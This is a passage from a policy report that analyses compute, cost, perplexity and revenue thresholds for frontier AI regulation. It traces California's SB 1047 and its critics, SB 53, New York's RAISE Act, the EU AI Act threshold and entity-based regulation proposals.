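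The point about motives applies to some objections more than others. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will refuse to give up open models to prevent it, however the agency is designed. But the commenter who predicted a rubber stamp said it would be a problem even for people who cared only about AI takeover. Whether that commenter believes dangerous models exist has no effect on how likely an overloaded regulator is to miss one. In July, 1a3orn had already written in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* that people who propose an AI policy without looking for its downsides are probably doing something closer to propaganda.

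### Effective compute and the falling line

Another objection came from a commenter who took the danger seriously and wanted the Center to be frank about the cost. Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. This improvement is called algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by the gain in efficiency since some base year gives its effective compute:

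effective compute = actual FLOP × g^t

Here g is the yearly improvement and t is years since the base year. The commenter supposed that 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the methods used for GPT-4, is dangerous. If efficiency doubles every year, it rises about a thousandfold in ten years, because 2^10 = 1,024. A developer could then reach the dangerous level with about 10^24 actual FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, the same thousandfold gain takes about 6.3 years.

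A threshold fixed at 10^27 FLOP will miss dangerous models later on, but one that falls with the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model will eventually cover ordinary developers. Training with 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.4 million on H100s at $2 an hour, and hardware keeps getting cheaper. The commenter preferred a falling threshold, perhaps halving each year, and told the Center for AI Policy to admit that its law would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. There is no good reason to credit this argument to 1a3orn. The July stories included rules that technical progress had overtaken, but no calculation of this kind.

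Halving the threshold each year may also be too slow. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold will still be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP when 10^24 is enough to train a dangerous model.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to a threefold gain each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after pre-training. At those rates, a thousandfold gain takes at most about two and a half years. Scher presented this as a quick analysis, and his estimate may be too high if developers had trained their models to do well on the tests he used. Small models also learn from the outputs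 of large ones, so part of the gain depends on someone having paid for a large model first.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives some reason to think this problem is less severe. Earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but the paper's tests of important innovations on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. Somebody training a very small model has therefore gained far less than 22,000-fold, and a regulator might not have to pursue such developers. But a developer using 10^24 FLOP, which is more than Meta used for Llama 2 70B, already gets much of the benefit.

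Even a fixed compute threshold has some value if the largest developers reach each dangerous ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods help small developers catch up but also help the leaders move further ahead. The authority would see the first dangerous model and could warn everyone else before others could build similar models with far less compute. If efficiency tripled each year, it would have about six years before the compute needed fell a thousandfold. At Scher's highest rate, it would have less than two years.

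### Alternatives to counting FLOP

Some critics suggested other thresholds. Bleys proposed regulating any organisation with an AI compute budget above $100 million, which would cover the big laboratories and almost nobody else. Another suggestion was to set the threshold each year as a percentage of the best model's performance. A relative threshold would not come to cover ordinary developers just because the whole field had improved, but it would also stop covering a dangerous model once the best models were far enough ahead.

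Bleys could accept this because they thought the existing kind of language model could not plan or pursue objectives, and that any dangerous system would need an obviously new design. AI agents built on language models now carry out long software projects, so this reason for accepting it no longer holds.

The Center's 2024 draft bill adopted the tiers that Larsen had promised. *RTFB*, thezvi's commentary on the draft, quotes the definition of Tier 3, the "high-concern" systems. A system belonged in this tier if it either had at least one ability that could pose major security risks, or had abilities at or very near the frontier and so posed important threats that nobody yet fully understood. This definition is better targeted than a score of 70% on a general knowledge test. But the first condition requires somebody to test for dangerous abilities, which is hard to do reliably, and the second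 has the weakness of any threshold set relative to the frontier.

The bill apparently also gave the administrator unusual freedom to update technical definitions, subject to review by Congress. That would help with outdated rules, the problem in 1a3orn's story about Alice, but it would also give officials more of the discretion that caused trouble in the story about chip permits. thezvi still thought one of the draft's thresholds was too low. Congress never passed the bill, and the Center stopped most of its work after May 2025 for lack of money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy*.

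A law could also draw its line by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the formula averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options. Lower is better. Because perplexity measures the finished model, it directly reflects better training methods, and a regulator doesn't have to guess how much capability a FLOP currently produces. It also doesn't depend on testers finding the right way to bring out a particular skill. That matters for open-weight models, since users may discover new ways to draw out abilities after release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

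But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it a much better programmer or agent without making it any better at predicting text. Under a limit on perplexity, a laboratory could keep its model just within the limit and focus on reinforcement learning instead. A developer could also make a model predict badly on the text used for the official measurement. Total training compute would at least include the reinforcement learning, provided the rule also counted all compute used after pre-training.

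## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Unlike the draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, a separate group, SB 1047 passed a legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

The bill did not create a licence. A developer decided for itself whether its model was covered, wrote its own safety protocol and filed paperwork with the state, and the attorney general could sue if it broke the rules. The clearest guide to the spring text is *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (Mowshowitz, 2024), by the blogger who posts as thezvi. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure its parameters against theft, be able to shut it down, and say how it would test for "hazardous capabilities". The text defined these as abilities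 that would make any of the following significantly easier:

- using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could rule these out could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the requirements. It could claim the exemption even before training if the new model would be weaker than a model that was already exempt.

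### Which models the bill covered

The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, models with similar benchmark scores, and models that scored lower but had similar general capability. By May, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well on the usual benchmarks as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 FLOP.

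The second condition was there to deal with algorithmic efficiency. Its standard stayed at the 2024 level, so the compute needed to meet it would fall each year. If efficiency triples yearly, the amount after t years is:

10^26 / 3^t

The costs below assume H100 chips at $2 an hour, as before, with no fall in price.

| Year | Compute that matches the 2024 standard | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
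| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| 2030 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $190,000 |

The 2030 figure is about a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 2 70B. It may be too low, since small training runs seem to gain less from better methods than large ones do. But even if the true figure is ten times higher, a small company could afford the run.

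Being covered would not always have meant much work for a developer. If developers had shown by 2030 that models at the 2024 level were harmless, the small company could have claimed an exemption by certifying that its own model was weaker than one of those. It would still have had to sign under penalty of perjury and watch for signs that the certification was wrong. Small developers would have faced the full requirements only if models at that level were hazardous, and Mowshowitz thought they should in that case, because using less compute doesn't change what a model can do.

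Critics also found the clause vague. *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, from the investment firm Air Street, reported a concern that one badly trained model above 10^26 FLOP could set the standard very low, and that a big company might train one deliberately to burden its competitors. Mowshowitz replied that the text plainly referred to what a state-of-the-art training run of that size would achieve, but suggested making this explicit.

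A revision of 3 July dropped the performance clause, so the bill covered only models that had both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by opponents, said that the revision did little else. That understates the change, because the bill no longer covered a small company in 2030 that spent less than $100 million on compute for a model. A state body could adjust the FLOP figure, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that only the legislature could alter the dollar figure.

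The new definition had the opposite weakness, because its effective compute threshold would rise as chips got cheaper, while better methods reduced the compute needed for any given ability. If compute became four times cheaper, $100 million would pay for about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model would have to exceed that to be covered. A model that cost $20 million would be exempt however dangerous it was.

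In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best closed ones. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, less than a fifteenth of the bill's cost threshold. Under the spring text, DeepSeek would at least have had to consider whether V3 matched the 2024 standard.

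### Fine-tuned models

The spring bill put no requirements on anyone who modified an existing model, and made the original developer responsible for the result. It didn't say how much modification would end that responsibility. Mowshowitz gave the example of a company that takes Meta's largest Llama model and trains it with another 10^27 FLOP. Meta would have been responsible for a system that was mostly the other company's work, while that company would have had no duties. He proposed moving responsibility to the new developer once it had used either 25% as much compute as the original training or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower.

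In the final bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that much compute costs about $42 million, so the $10 million condition would have mattered only if prices fell sharply.

This fixed the example but left open-weight developers responsible for models that others had modified extensively. Someone could use almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a downloaded model, nearly 80% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, and the original developer would still have had duties concerning the result. Context Fund objected that the requirement to prevent harmful modifications would make large open models hard to develop in California. This is the most serious objection about open models, because developers can't control what others do with parameters they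 have released. They could, however, test before release whether cheap fine-tuning makes the model dangerous.

### The case against the bill

1a3orn published an essay on SB 1047 that the bill's opponents included on a reading list. The essay's text was not available for this report, so the comparisons below with the 2023 stories are inferences.

Air Street brought an older argument of 1a3orn's into the debate, citing 1a3orn for the point that safety groups described their proposals as affecting a tiny fraction of models while seeking rules that would have stopped the release of Llama 2. One of these groups, the Center for AI Safety, had suggested regulating models above 10^23 FLOP, which would have covered Llama 2 70B. SB 1047 set its threshold a thousand times higher, so the complaint has little to do with what the bill required, though it is a fair reason to watch what the bill's sponsors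 might ask for next.

Of the 2023 stories, the one about Darren's licence is the closest to SB 1047, but the resemblance is partial. Under SB 1047, developers needed no permission, and they had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled. The bill would also have left Alice's company freer to choose its own tests, since it didn't prescribe a list. Its effect on open models depended on whether those models turned out to be hazardous, which was irrelevant under Darren's law.

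Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued that the harm threshold would ban open models by accident. The FBI put 2023 cybercrime losses at about $12.5 billion. If 5% of criminals used the best open model, it would be involved in about $625 million of damage, even if the criminals would have done just as well without it. Mowshowitz answered that ordinary fraud didn't count, because the bill required an attack on critical infrastructure, autonomous crime or something comparably severe. The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

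He did accept a related problem, which was that the bill compared a harm with what people could do without *any* covered model. If such models made all work easier, they would make crime easier too, and a developer might be blamed because a criminal had used its model to manage payroll. He wanted the bill to compare the harm with what people could do using covered models already known to be safe. The final text partly addressed this by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is much like 1a3orn's substitution test.

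Dean Ball, a policy analyst then working on state and local government, opposed the bill from the start. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (Ball, 2024), he wrote that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He was wrong about the models of the time, none of which reached the threshold. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he made the narrower claim that the performance clause could apply to many start-ups in future. The table above supports this claim, and legislators later removed the clause.

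Ball's remaining objection was about the burden of proof. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that the bill would be needed only if models became too dangerous to release openly and Meta or another rich company ignored good practice and released one anyway. He thought neither was certain to happen, but conceded that if both did, the amended bill would be among the gentlest ways to deal with the problem.

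That concession makes the dispute mostly about timing. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted the International AI Safety Report's point that early measures may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. Ball's argument would be strongest if the bill were expensive and the danger never came. But the paperwork would have cost comparatively little for a company spending over $100 million on a training run, so his case depends more on whether the bill would have discouraged safe open releases or led to stricter laws.

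### Bad-faith readings and conditional support

Much of the argument was about how far to trust the people who would enforce the law. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, thought no developer could honestly do so, since users could reliably get around the safeguards of every existing model. She said it would be better to drop the bill or ban covered models outright.

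Mowshowitz replied that reasonable assurance is a term from auditing, where it means a high level of confidence short of certainty. He said developers should assume that users will defeat the safeguards, and should then consider what the model could do. He believed he could give such assurance for every model available at the time. He also complained that critics read bills as if their worst enemies would enforce every clause as destructively as possible and no court would step in. He thought this was an excellent way to find loopholes but a poor way to predict what would happen.

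1a3orn's 2023 stories can be read as that exercise. But Mowshowitz's faith in courts does not resolve all the worries they raise, because a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider what a lawsuit might cost, even one the developer would probably win. Legislators seem to have found this concern at least partly persuasive. The final bill asked for "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard, and dropped the criminal penalty for perjury. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the bill also replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member board whose guidance on preventing risks was not mandatory.

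Some of the opposition was mistaken. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* identified false claims about the standard of safety, perjury, the "kill switch" and which developers the bill covered. It said legislators had changed the text partly to satisfy people who believed these claims.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave more qualified support in *Thoughts on SB 1047* (Greenblatt, 2024). He too wanted to remove the performance clause, because benchmarks are easy to game and a pure FLOP threshold would limit the law to expensive models. He acknowledged that a model of 10^25 FLOP might become dangerous and escape the law, but considered this a reasonable tradeoff.

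Greenblatt acknowledged that the bill would restrict some open-weight models. A developer could release the weights of a model above 10^26 FLOP if tests found no hazardous capabilities, but if tests did find them, the bill in effect barred open release until society was better defended. Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable trade-off because nobody can reverse a release, though he didn't think it was clear-cut. He was less sure about the bill's threshold for hazardous capabilities. He would have preferred a threshold something like the ability to let a small, moderately competent team kill more than a million people, and he thought that barring open release below the level of substantial risk was probably a mistake.

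Greenblatt's argument is more useful to someone with 1a3orn's concerns than a general defence of regulation, because he specifies when the restriction would be wrong. He added that he would oppose the bill if developers couldn't get exemptions for models they had good reason to think safe. Legislators later removed the exemption. Greenblatt regretted this in an update, saying it made the bill more burdensome without improving safety.

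### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

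The first objection is correct but incomplete, and it is an awkward reason to veto this version. An earlier version of the bill also covered some cheaper models, but legislators removed that clause because critics feared it would hurt small developers. If small models are as dangerous as Newsom suggested, California needed a broader law, which those critics would have liked even less. One commenter on the EA Forum post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* guessed that the stated reason was almost entirely lip service, but offered no evidence about Newsom's motives.

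After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025 recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation. The experts found that training compute was the most attractive cost-based threshold, but worked best in combination with other measures. They were sceptical of thresholds based on general facts about a company, such as its number of employees, because a small AI company can build a very capable model.

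### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU threshold

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law that December. The version the legislature passed in June used SB 1047's two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if that training cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul later brought the act close to SB 53.

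| Law | Compute threshold | Test of company size | Updating | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in yearly revenue for the fullest duties | a state department recommends changes yearly from 2027 | in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in yearly revenue | a new state office reports yearly | takes effect in January 2027 |
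| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | the European Commission can change the threshold | duties since August 2025, Commission fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 did. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't bar the release of a dangerous model. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. California therefore enacted a version of the substitution test, though there is no evidence that legislators took it from 1a3orn.

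The revenue test protects small companies better than a FLOP threshold can. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later modifications, so a start-up might become a "frontier developer" just by fine-tuning someone else's very large model. Without $500 million in revenue, that start-up would escape the heaviest duties. The test has an obvious gap, however, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would also escape them.

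David Sacks estimates that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which would make SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP now about a tenth of it. The law still covers the leading developers, but it will cover more developers each year unless the legislature raises the threshold, which the state department can only recommend.

The European threshold, at about $14 million of compute, is already low enough to test the worry about ordinary developers. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. By coincidence, SB 1047's performance clause would have set roughly the same threshold in 2026. The European threshold is easier to update than California's, since the Commission can move it without a new act, and a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. But a small company whose model is above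 the threshold gets no relief for being small, and an open-weight model above it loses the exemptions the Act gives to other open models.

These laws haven't yet stopped large open releases. Meta, in California, and Mistral, in France, both released large open models in October 2026. This counts against predictions that any binding rule based on compute would end open development, though the Commission had been able to impose fines for only two months by then.

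### Regulating companies

Ball later helped develop an alternative. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law should select companies by their spending on AI research and development, suggesting a threshold of about $1 billion a year. The rules would cover a company's conduct as a whole, including its security and what it does with unreleased models.

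Regulating companies by their budgets avoids several of the problems with SB 1047. A company's budget doesn't depend on how training methods improve, and nobody has to decide when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one. A company also couldn't avoid regulation by splitting its work among several models that each fall just below a threshold. The proposal would cover a well-funded laboratory without revenue but exempt academic groups and small open-weight developers. It would probably suit someone with 1a3orn's worry about incumbents, since the burden falls on the richest companies by design, though 1a3orn may see it differently.

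The proposal would not cover a dangerous model from a company that spends $50 million a year. Newsom objected to the same kind of gap in SB 1047. Like a fixed compute threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach makes most sense if the largest companies reach each dangerous ability well before anyone else. If a small developer can soon match them, governments would need another rule for the model itself, and would again have to decide how to recognise a dangerous one.
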